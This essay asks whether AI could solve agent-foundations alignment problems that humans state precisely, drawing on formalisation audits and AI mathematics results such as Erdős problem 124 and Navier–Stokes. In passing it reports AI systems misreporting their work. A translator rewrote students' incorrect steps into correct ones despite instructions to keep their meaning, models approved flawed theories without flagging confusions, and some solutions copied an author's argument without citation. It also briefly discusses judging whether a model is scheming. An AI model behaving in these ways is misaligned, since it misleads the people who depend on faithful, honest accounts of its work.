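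The problem of combining evidence also remains. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and someone who has read them still sees a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability of scheming is then about 10%, even if every experiment was done correctly.

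Stating the problems early could make this worse. If AI proves a hundred theorems from one theorist's definition of trust and the definition is wrong, none of them will bear on the real question. People could mistake what is little more than one person's opinion for a large body of evidence. An AI could pick out the few theorems that matter so that people have less to read, but they would then have to trust its choice, as Bowkis and colleagues point out about research papers.

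A better protection is to have several people define the same idea separately, from different starting points. The automated researchers' results are a loose parallel, since improvement on one benchmark didn't generalise but improvement on several did. Theorists who follow the strategy might therefore do more good by producing three rival definitions of trust than by perfecting one.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

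A discussion under a forum copy of Carlsmith's essay raised a problem that neither proofs nor benchmarks address. One commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Some sources said about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter thought the researchers who reported 1 millisecond had measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between cells, and had wrongly assumed that it left by reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so resolving the disagreement required someone to question whether the researchers were measuring what they thought they were.

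Carlsmith replied that this takes conceptual thinking, but that people can probably test the explanation by experiment once an AI suggests it. The commenter was more worried about cases where the AI suggests nothing. If an AI is asked whether a paper lacks a key concept and names one, a person can usually check the answer, but if it replies "nope, looks good", nobody can verify that the paper is complete. The commenter had already seen language models approve a theory without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

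Another participant proposed lower standards. An AI might only need to raise every consideration it already knows about, or to be not much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. Carlsmith added that AI companies face much the same problem when they want a model to suggest a better network design, so they have a strong incentive to solve it. The commenter roughly agreed, but thought it was an open question which methods would make AI good at such work. Commercial pressure may not help agent foundations as much. A company that fails to find a better design can at least compare its model with a competitor's, but no such comparison would reveal a gap in a theory of trust.

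Having humans state the problems does not prevent omissions, because the solver works with the concepts it receives. An AI could have solved all fourteen problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda without addressing subsystem alignment, which MIRI added only in 2018.

People could at least measure how often a model overlooks this kind of gap. They could give it an old problem list and ask what is missing, although if the list was published, the model has probably read the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better source, the working records of finished research projects, including drafts and meeting notes. A model could receive the records up to the week before the researchers realised what they had overlooked, and its reply would show whether it could have told them. But such a test can only use gaps that people eventually found.

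## The objection that a precise problem loses the original question

A theorist who states a problem precisely also decides what to leave out. Some people in the field suspect that precise problems in agent foundations usually leave out what mattered. If so, AI could solve every problem it is given and still leave the original questions open.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, comes closest to saying that nobody can hand these questions to someone else. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he calls alignment, which MIRI once presented as a maths problem, more of a "philosophical / conceptual / mental-phenomenology problem". By this he partly means that researchers have to examine how their own minds work. He finds that people rarely do this when directed to, and that they don't leave a hard question unresolved for years or make progress while treating their main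 concepts as provisional. He isn't sure why, and admits he may be deluded.

This is one researcher's impression of people, and he doesn't discuss AI solvers. An AI has no career to protect, so it might keep a question open longer than a person would. But developers train current models largely by rewarding finished answers, which encourages them to settle questions early.

Jeremy Gillen of Resolution has a milder worry. In announcing his team, he writes that without curiosity as a motive it is "easy to slip away from the deep confusions" that researchers ultimately need to resolve. He isn't arguing against delegation, and he plans to try using AI. But his warning applies to the strategy, because people can solve a precise problem without sharing its motivation. A number theorist who finds a nearby problem more interesting than the one she was given will work on that instead, with no reason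 to ask whether it still bears on trust between agents.

A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* finds many of the field's problems ill-defined or too hard, and blames the difficulty on programs, which are so varied that it is hard to prove anything about them in general. Theorists can restrict themselves to programs with more structure, but this makes it harder to keep the problems relevant to AI. For example, we can prove that two FairBots cooperate because a FairBot only searches for one kind of proof, but nobody plans to deploy an AI like that.

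### If 7 × 8 were 54

The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem is the counterlogical, a claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a MIRI-supported paper, explains why agents need such claims. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will select exactly one action. If that action is to cooperate, then "this program defects" is false in much the same way as "7 × 8 = 54", since anyone can refute it by working through the code. But to choose well, the program has to consider what would happen if it defected.

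Suppose 7 × 8 were 54. Since 8 × 8 is 7 × 8 plus 8, it seems that 8 × 8 would be 62. Calculators of different makes would presumably all show 54 for 7 × 8. But 7 × 8 is also 28 + 28, so we would have 56 = 54 and therefore 2 = 0, from which any statement follows. We therefore have to accept some consequences of the change and reject others, and nothing in arithmetic determines which.

A natural next step is to list the properties that an account of counterlogicals should have, and then ask a mathematician or an AI to find one. Three seem reasonable:

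1. Whatever we suppose holds in the supposed situation. If we suppose "A and B", then B holds.
2. Wording doesn't matter. If two statements are provably equivalent, the same things would follow from each.
3. A false supposition doesn't imply everything.

No account can have all three properties. Let A be "this program defects", which is provably false, and let B be any statement, such as "the program's owner wins the lottery". Then "A and B" is provably false too. Any two provably false statements are provably equivalent, so by the second property the same things follow from A as from "A and B". By the first property, B follows from "A and B", so B also follows from A. Since B can be any statement, every statement follows from A, which contradicts the third property.

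An AI could find this argument very quickly, but someone then has to choose which property to weaken. The second is the obvious candidate, but the program should still be able to conclude that if it defected, its copy would too. So the theorist again has to say what counts as a copy. *Distance Functions are Hard*, a forum post, calls defining the similarity of two algorithms an outstanding open problem. Its author and a small group worked on it for only a couple of hours at a 2018 summer programme, and gave up after realising that none of their promising ideas made sense. They apparently could not find even a first definition to improve.

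How far the change should spread depends on what the counterlogical is for. For an agent to cooperate with its copies, the change has to spread from one program to another. It should stop much sooner when the aim is to predict what a child who believes 7 × 8 = 54 will write in the rest of a test, because she may know 8 × 8 by heart. Writing the list of properties is in this sense already philosophical work, because a solver who received only the list could not tell which aim was intended.

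But this kind of philosophical work can succeed, as it did with logical uncertainty. The example of counterlogicals shows only that the philosophy has to come before the mathematics.

### From an ordinary wish to a theorem

It is even harder to turn an ordinary wish, such as "I want my AI to be trying to help me", into a theorem. An AI that is good at mathematics might first study which programs rewrite themselves into which others, looking for sets whose programs only ever become other programs in the same set. It might then study which programs make it easier for the agents around them to reach their own goals. Eventually it might prove a theorem of the form "if you run a program from this set, you win".

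Each step could be good mathematics, but the theorem is useful only if "you win" means that the program is trying to help. Someone has to supply that meaning, and nobody knew how to define "help" in the first place. People often write down the wrong problem even in pure mathematics, where the task is easier because terms usually have agreed definitions.

### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online collection of Paul Erdős's questions. The problem starts with a list of all the powers of several bases. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list contains 1, 3, 9 and so on, then 1, 4, 16 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether every sufficiently large number can be made by adding powers from the list, using each at most once, provided that the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every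 base d is at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

We can, and the argument is short:

1. Let x be any power on the list. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
2. Over all the bases, the smaller powers therefore add up to at least x − 1.
3. Suppose the powers used so far make every number up to their total T. The next power is at most T + 1, so including it leaves no gap, and we can now make every number up to the new total.

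The third step is a known result, Brown's criterion. A 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues contains a harder version of the question, in which the sums may not use the number 1 and the bases must have no common factor. The argument fails for this version because, without the 1s, the totals in step 2 can fall short by as much as the number of bases.

According to Bloom's comments in the chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the easy version comes from two fairly obscure collections of problems that Erdős published in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the hard version in mind and miswrote it. As weak evidence against this, he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have missed it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, thought that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

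The Lean code did not cause this confusion. Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the formal statement faithfully captured a slightly stronger form of the question on the website. The formal statement at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The website reproduced a question that Erdős had published. If the original question was lost, Erdős lost it when he restated it, and nobody could have discovered that by comparing the Lean code with the website.

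People knew there was a harder question because the 1996 paper still existed, but an alignment theorist's intention may exist only in her head or in a few emails. On the other hand, nobody seems to have noticed the easy argument for 28 years, until Aristotle found it within hours and its answer exposed a defect in the question.

### How often the statement is wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's public collection of problems in Lean, distinguishes three ways a formal statement can go wrong. The informal statement may be right but mistranslated, it may rely on unwritten conventions, or it may not be what its author meant, as perhaps with problem 124.

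Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection, but an audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Contributors have corrected 291 errors across the 7,559 statements, but this doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many remain.

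Other studies examined statements translated by AI. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people reviewed AI-written Lean statements. *FormalEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of statements that an AI judge had accepted, and *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates individual steps of students' proofs.

| Source | Sample | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 statements in a reviewed collection | at least 14 |
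| *Beyond Compilation* | 59 AI-written statements | 12 |
| *FormalEvolve* | 50 accepted statements from each of three methods | 7 or 8 of each 50 |
| *LeanSide* | 1,038 correct student steps | 18 |
| *LeanSide* | 117 incorrect student steps | 22 |

*M2F* (2026) reports a better result. A human expert checked every textbook theorem that the study used as a proof target and found nothing to correct. The result in *h1* (2026) is worse, though the sample is small. The AI prover proved eight targets from Google DeepMind's collection, but two of those statements needed repairs first.

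The rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are. *Fyan* (2026) re-checked 300 statements against a single strict criterion, which allows a formal statement to differ from the text only in ways a reader sees at a glance. This changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way. In *Beyond Compilation*, a majority of human reviewers accepted 44 of the 46 statements that AI judges had approved, but only 34 received a score of at least 9 from every available reviewer.

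The most worrying result for alignment in *LeanSide* is that the system handled correct and incorrect steps differently. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean will not compile such a statement, so the system kept revising it until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake. This happened in 12 cases, although the system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Similarly, a theorist with an incoherent idea of trust could receive a coherent definition of something else and never learn that her idea was incoherent.

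These figures probably understate the difficulty in agent foundations, where most of the work is writing definitions. According to *MathAtlas* (2026), earlier studies of faithfulness used olympiad or undergraduate mathematics and did not test definitions. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a statement's meaning depends on the mathematics around it and on unstated conventions. A textbook supplies most of that context, but there is much less of it for "trust" or "help", so reviewers might not even agree on whether a formal statement is faithful.

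### Checking a definition of help

Mathematicians have several ways to catch a wrong statement before or after someone solves it. To see how far they would help in alignment, take this definition: an AI helps a person if, whatever goal g she has, she is at least as likely to reach it with the AI running as without it. In symbols,

P(g | AI on) ≥ P(g | AI off) for every goal g.

We can test this definition by looking for trivial solutions. A program that does nothing meets it, unless the possible goals include "no AI is running", in which case no program does. We could exclude goals about the AI itself and require a clear improvement on at least one goal. A program that only tells the time would then qualify, so we would have to require more. Ideally, we would also prove that no similarly useless program meets the final definition.

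Google DeepMind's collection has a similar check. Its AI prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, which mainly reveals errors in them. John Baez gives an example from another system, Aristotle, which found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting a mistake in the formalisation. But this check only catches errors that make a problem easy to prove or disprove. Half of the 14 unfaithful statements in the audit were at least as hard as the intended ones, so they could easily have passed. A failed search also doesn't show that no easy solution exists.

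**Test cases.** More than a third of the statements in Google DeepMind's collection are small tests and basic facts that help to check definitions. For our definition, we might require these verdicts:

- An AI that accurately translates a letter for someone helps her.
- An AI that persuades someone to give up the piano, so that she settles for an easier hobby, doesn't help her.
- An AI that warns someone that her planned investment is a fraud helps her, even though she drops the plan.

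The definition doesn't specify when the person has the goal. If g is her goal at the start, the definition gets the piano case right, because she is less likely to learn the piano, but it gets the fraud case wrong, because she is also less likely to make the investment. If g is her goal at the end, the definition can get the fraud case right, but the AI that talked her out of the piano counts as helping her with the easier hobby. To get both cases right, we need to distinguish informing someone from manipulating her, which may be harder than the original problem.

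It is useful to learn this before an AI spends a month proving theorems about the definition. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of and that people agree on.

All three test cases are about the results of the AI's actions, but we originally wanted an AI that is *trying* to help. Under a rival definition, an AI is trying to help if it chooses the action it expects to serve the person's goals best. An AI that recommends the wrong medicine in good faith meets this definition but fails the one based on results. If we had only the definition based on results, we might not have noticed that it leaves out whether the AI is trying.

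The rival definition has its own difficulties. We would need to find goals and expectations inside a neural network, which brings back the question of what it means for a system to be built like an agent. An AI that used the definition to choose its actions would also need an account of counterlogicals, because it would have to know what would happen if it acted differently.

In mathematics, different readings of a problem can have different answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI system's work on part of Erdős problem 741, which uses the word "density" without specifying which kind. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the lower density version is still open. Where a problem contained several possible questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the one that seemed to capture its "spirit", usually the hardest.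 This rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but the hardest definition of help isn't necessarily the one people want.

Agreement between rival definitions is evidence that they capture the original question. Mathematicians came to trust Turing's definition of computation partly because very different definitions turned out to cover exactly the same problems. But agreement is persuasive only if the definitions are independent, and ten definitions from one AI model would not be.

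When a solution is unsatisfactory, somebody can revise the problem. In the thread Nguyễn started, Joseph Myers observes that a statement may be much easier than its author intended, and that people can often reformulate it to keep the idea and rule out the easy argument.

Erdős problem 978 went through this process. The problem was whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime to the power k − 2 divides them. If some prime to that power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalise the question, the statement excluded this case and required k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

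Restating a problem works only if somebody remembers what the problem was for. It can also go on indefinitely. After we exclude the program that does nothing, the program that tells the time and the program that manipulates people, our definition of help may be little more than a list of exceptions. It would correctly classify every case we had considered, but we would have no reason to trust it on the next one.

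### Whether stating and solving can be separated

Aristotle solved problem 124 without needing to know what Erdős had meant, so in that sense solving the problem was completely separate from interpreting it. But people examined the question closely only after they had an answer, and then they had to decide whether it was the question they cared about.

Solving a problem also involves a good deal of formulation. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. An AI that proves hard theorems by itself must be able to find such statements. This is some evidence that AI could also help with definitions, but definitions are harder to test. We can test a lemma by checking whether it helps prove the theorem, but we have no similar test for a definition of trust until somebody decides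 what the definition is for.

An answer can even show that the problem has no solution in the form its author wanted, as with the three properties of counterlogicals. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a forum post, suggests trying to show this for the whole field of agent foundations. Its author thinks the field's central question may be ill-posed, but says nobody has a principled argument for this, so people fail and give up. A refutation would be progress, and AI could do much of the work of finding one.

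People can hand each precise version of a problem to an AI, but someone who still understands the original question has to examine each result and decide whether to accept it or to restate or abandon the problem. If Benson-Tilsen is right that few people will stay with such questions for years, the shortage of those people may limit the strategy more than any weakness in the AI.

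## What AI systems have shown at solving problems and at posing them

People who state problems now for AI to solve later are betting that AI will be much better at solving problems than at finding good ones. There is plenty of evidence about how well AI solves problems, nearly all of it from mathematics in 2026. There is much less about how well it poses them, partly because nobody has worked out how to test that.

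### Questions from mathematicians' own research

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own work to test whether AI could do research mathematics without help (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had already answered each one in about five pages but had never put the answers online, so no model could have seen them in training. They gave everyone a week to try the questions.

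Most of the questions in First Proof were lemmas, or intermediate steps in larger projects. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that it takes significant effort to identify such a lemma as a crucial step, and people had done this before giving the questions to any AI. They describe proving a well-posed statement as the last and best-specified stage of research. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that changes their shape. First Proof did not test whether AI could do work comparable to Thurston's or Hamilton's.

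According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the public models the test's organisers tried confidently produced ten proofs, two of which survived expert review. OpenAI thought six of its attempts, from an unreleased model, were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one. OpenAI's attempts also involved human experts, so they are poor evidence of what AI could do alone.

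The organisers ran the next round themselves and describe it in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They gave four AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only routine corrections that nobody would have to check. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system, which used three companies' chatbots to vet and improve ChatGPT's answers, solved six of the ten problems. Together, the four systems solved seven.

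Six out of ten probably understates how well AI would do on a typical lemma, because the organisers had let several models try each candidate problem beforehand for up to half an hour, and none of the final ten had been solved that way. On the other hand, every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, which nobody can guarantee for an open problem.

The time people had taken to solve a problem was a poor guide to how AI would do on it. Larry Guth solved his geometry problem in about two weeks as a postdoc, working on it a third of the time, but no AI system made substantial progress on it. Another problem, about equations with random noise, took three mathematicians four to five weeks and needed their different kinds of expertise, yet one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems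 AI didn't solve tended to be further from anything already in the literature.

Richard Schwartz's problem for First Proof was very close to a result he had already published. He had spent about four years, off and on, finding a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He restated the problem for surfaces made of triangles so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem, but would have to invent a proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. Three systems translated the argument. Several solutions copied his phrases and notation line by line without citing him.

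### What the person who poses the question already knows

A problem by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov shows how much a question can leave unspecified even when every term in it is defined. Some biased coins each land heads with probability p, and each has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of those that land heads is p on average. For which values of p is the chance that this total is at least p also at least p, whatever the weights?

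Two coins of equal weight rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. At p = 0.6, for example, both must land heads, which has a probability of only 0.36. Three equal coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.4, at least two must land heads, which has a probability of 0.352. At p = 1/2 the claim is true, because swapping heads and tails turns every total below a half into one above it.

That leaves p up to 1/3, where Milojević and Sudakov suspect the claim may hold. But they had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and thought that proving it for the whole range might be about as hard as resolving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. Their question asks about every value of p, so a solver who reads only the question can't know that such a tiny range would be worth proving. AI systems did find their own arguments for this problem, and mathematicians who knew the subject were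 there to judge them.

Sucharit Sarkar's problem is a stronger example of this. Its new element was the definition of a space built from the ways of pairing up letters in a word. Sarkar wrote beforehand that the challenge was to understand the definition, and that the space's properties were then fairly easy to work out. An AI that solved the problem would have done the smaller part of the research, because Sarkar had already supplied the definition.

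### Points at distance one

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A large square grid of n points with spacing 1 has about 2n pairs of points at distance 1, because each interior point has four such neighbours. Shrinking the grid can give more pairs. If the unit of length is √5 grid steps, each interior point has eight others one unit away, because 5 = 1² + 2², and there are about 4n pairs. If the unit is √65 steps, each has sixteen, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and there are about 8n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids, in the sense that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A disproof means that, for some ε, arbitrarily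 large sets of points exceed this bound.

The problem suits an AI solver because Erdős already stated it, its definitions are settled, and what would refute it is clear. Epoch AI, which cites this result, noted in July that even AI's most impressive contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

It can be hard to tell how much of a proof is new. In August OpenAI published ten more results on long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high dimensions. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that the paper presents as original but that a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising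 his research. Recognising the argument took someone who knew the 2016 paper.

### A prize problem with two questions in it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that about 10,000 AI agents working together had solved the problem in 88 hours.

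Fefferman's description contains four statements, and a proof of any of them counts as a solution. Statement A is that a smooth flow always stays smooth if there is no outside force. Statement C is that, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, the flow does not stay smooth. B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that repeat in space. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

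But C allows a force and A does not, so both could be true. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. It is unclear whether the proof can be extended to flows without a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls allowing the force "a controversial loophole". A leading expert wrote this problem, and mathematicians had 26 years to read it. An alignment theorist's first definition of trust will get far less scrutiny before an AI starts work on it.

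The main idea of the proof came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combined them into a flow with a singularity. But the combined force was no longer smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI agents found a way to keep it smooth. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

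People also chose which problems the agents worked on. OpenAI's staff started after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each open problem and added some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. When nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Much of what mathematicians mean by taste is choosing a simpler related problem and then deciding which hard problem its solution makes approachable.

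The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent about a year working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with help from AI. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the company learned from the rumour that such problems might be ready to be solved. In the passage Willison quotes, Tao worries that mathematicians will respond by no longer sharing promising directions. If they stop sharing them, AI solvers will have fewer well-chosen questions to work on.

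A computer has checked the Lean version of the proof, but Bastounis and colleagues object that it does not match the written one. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the result but have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". The Clay institute will consider a prize only if a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

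In agent foundations, it matters whether people can read a proof, even when the proof is correct. Theorists found out what was wrong with the agent that takes the five by following the proof step by step. If nobody can follow a 166-page proof of a theorem about trust, theorists will know that the theorem is true, but they may not notice that it is true for an uninteresting reason.

### Hundreds of results from about 4,000 attempts

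On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so elaborate steering like that in the Navier–Stokes project was evidently not always necessary.

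thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, collects mathematicians' reactions, which range from delight to something like grief. One result concerns how fast a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. The previous record was roughly n^2.37, and the new bound is n^2.25, although nobody has found a case where it is faster in practice. Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that for a certain kind of puzzle it is extremely hard even to tell the nearly solvable ones from the hopeless ones. Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her.

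Humans posed all of these questions and had worked on some of them for decades. Experts will need some time to determine how much of each proof is new.

The results also differ in how thoroughly they have been checked. Many have Lean proofs, though the code does not always state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the claim that single agents solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. Checking a proof in Lean can show that it is correct, but not how much help the model had in finding it.

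A list of successes also gives little indication of how often AI fails unless we know how many problems the system tried. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark Adamczewski and Bloom described in September, consists of 68 open problems. Each system could spend up to $300 or 72 hours on a problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Who chose the problems |
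|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 6 by the best system | Mathematicians who had already solved them |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 2 | Adamczewski and Bloom, from Erdős's open questions |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results, some of them partial | OpenAI |

The three rates are 60%, 3% and at most about 9% if each group counts as one problem. They come from different models and very different problems, so the order means little. Even a strong solver fails on most of the open problems it tries. Under this strategy, a theorist who states twenty problems can expect a few answers, but has no assurance that AI will solve any particular one, even after spending two years refining it.

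The November announcement of the Riemann proof also included a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions. Nobody outside the team had checked that claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it. No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, so it is too early to say whether it contains the kind of new theory that Epoch AI was watching for in July.

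### A hundred pages of machine-written problems

The best-known attempt to have AI pose alignment problems is Levine's repository, released as a work in progress. Claude and GPT wrote more than 100 pages for it, covering eight research agendas. Levine's own opening problem, about how much proof search FairBots need, illustrates what it takes to decide whether a problem is worth working on.

Suppose a system has an n-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P". The problem is to find the smallest upper bound on the length of its shortest proof of P.

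**Are the terms defined?** They are almost fully defined. The number of symbols in a proof depends on the formal system and the abbreviations it allows, so the smallest bound has no definite value until someone specifies both. Whether the bound grows like a polynomial should depend much less on these choices.

The problem has a trivial answer if its wording is taken literally. There are finitely many proofs of n symbols. A program can list them, pick out those that prove a sentence of the form "if P is provable, then P", and search for the shortest proof of each P. Löb's theorem guarantees that every search ends. The length of the longest of these shortest proofs is the number requested, for that n and that length of P. But the program would take far too long to run, and it does not show how much proof search FairBots need.

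Levine wants a polynomial with explicit constants, which rules this answer out. Part of the problem still looks fairly easy. The standard proof of Löb's theorem shows how to turn a proof of "if P is provable, then P" into a proof of P, so a patient logician should be able to get some polynomial bound by counting the symbols at each step. Making the bound small enough to be useful is harder.

The answer would matter less directly than it seems. A FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k symbols establishes "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P", which is weaker than "if P is provable, then P". Somebody has to extend the bound to that case before it applies to real programs, and those programs would still have to resemble the AI systems that people are worried about.

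An AI could probably do the first two checks, and might do them better than a person. The third depends on what the problem is for. Suppose 100 pages contain 200 problems and a knowledgeable person needs two hours to judge the relevance of each. That is 400 hours, or ten working weeks, which is much less time than writing 200 problems from scratch would take but still a lot for such a small field. If only one problem in 50 matters, those ten weeks yield four good problems. If one in five matters, they yield forty, and a theorist would struggle to match that. Nobody has published the true proportion, although knowing it would help us judge the strategy more than another solved conjecture would.

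### Why nobody has measured the gap

In their report on the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues write that conjectures, definitions and frameworks are at least as important as proofs, but say they have no concrete proposals for experiments to measure how well AI produces them. Thirty referees can settle whether a proof is right in a few days, but it may take years to learn whether a definition is useful. thezvi also accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expects this to take little more time.

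Professional mathematicians contribute the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems and rate how much a solution to each would matter, from moderate interest within a subfield to a major breakthrough. As a rough test of how well AI systems pose problems, experts could rate a mix of human and AI problems in the same way, without knowing which is which. The ratings would measure only first impressions, and an AI trained on what people like could do well on those. A better measure would be how many of the problems people were still working on a year later.

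The closest evidence comes from AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Because people supplied the questions, the study did not test whether agents can pose problems. It does suggest that agents can complete a project without recognising what would make a good answer, and posing a problem requires the same judgement. The evidence is weak because there were only two cases and the original researchers were the judges.

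OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities. It might keep this division of work for safety or control even if its models were good at choosing priorities. But OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to automate whatever it can, so it would probably say so if its models already chose research directions better than its staff.

In February, public models gave two good proofs in ten attempts on lemmas. By October, a model had produced results on hundreds of open problems. Models therefore got better at solving problems very fast in those eight months, but we have no comparable measurements of how well they pose them. The gap between solving and posing may have widened, or posing may have improved just as quickly without anyone noticing.

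### What carries over to agent foundations

AI's results in mathematics may overstate how well it would do in agent foundations. The famous mathematical problems had large literatures and definitions that people had tested for decades. On Navier–Stokes, the agents started from earlier work. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo gave reason to take singularities seriously in 2013, and Martínez-Zoroa developed his method in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. An AI asked to prove a theorem about trust between an agent and its successor would have only a few papers to start from, most of them about agents that reason by formal proof. If Williams is right that AI does worst on problems far from the literature, it will tend to do worst on the problems that theorists most need help with.

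Results in mathematics may also understate how well AI would do on alignment problems. Some of the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* have resisted good mathematicians for decades, and any easy ones have probably been solved already, whereas very few people have tried most alignment problems. A problem about FairBots or shutdown buttons that might take a logician two months could take an AI an afternoon. Automated researchers have improved on experts' ideas for fixing known model failures, which suggests that young fields contain easy progress. Even in mathematics, the short proof of Erdős problem 124 went unnoticed for 28 years.

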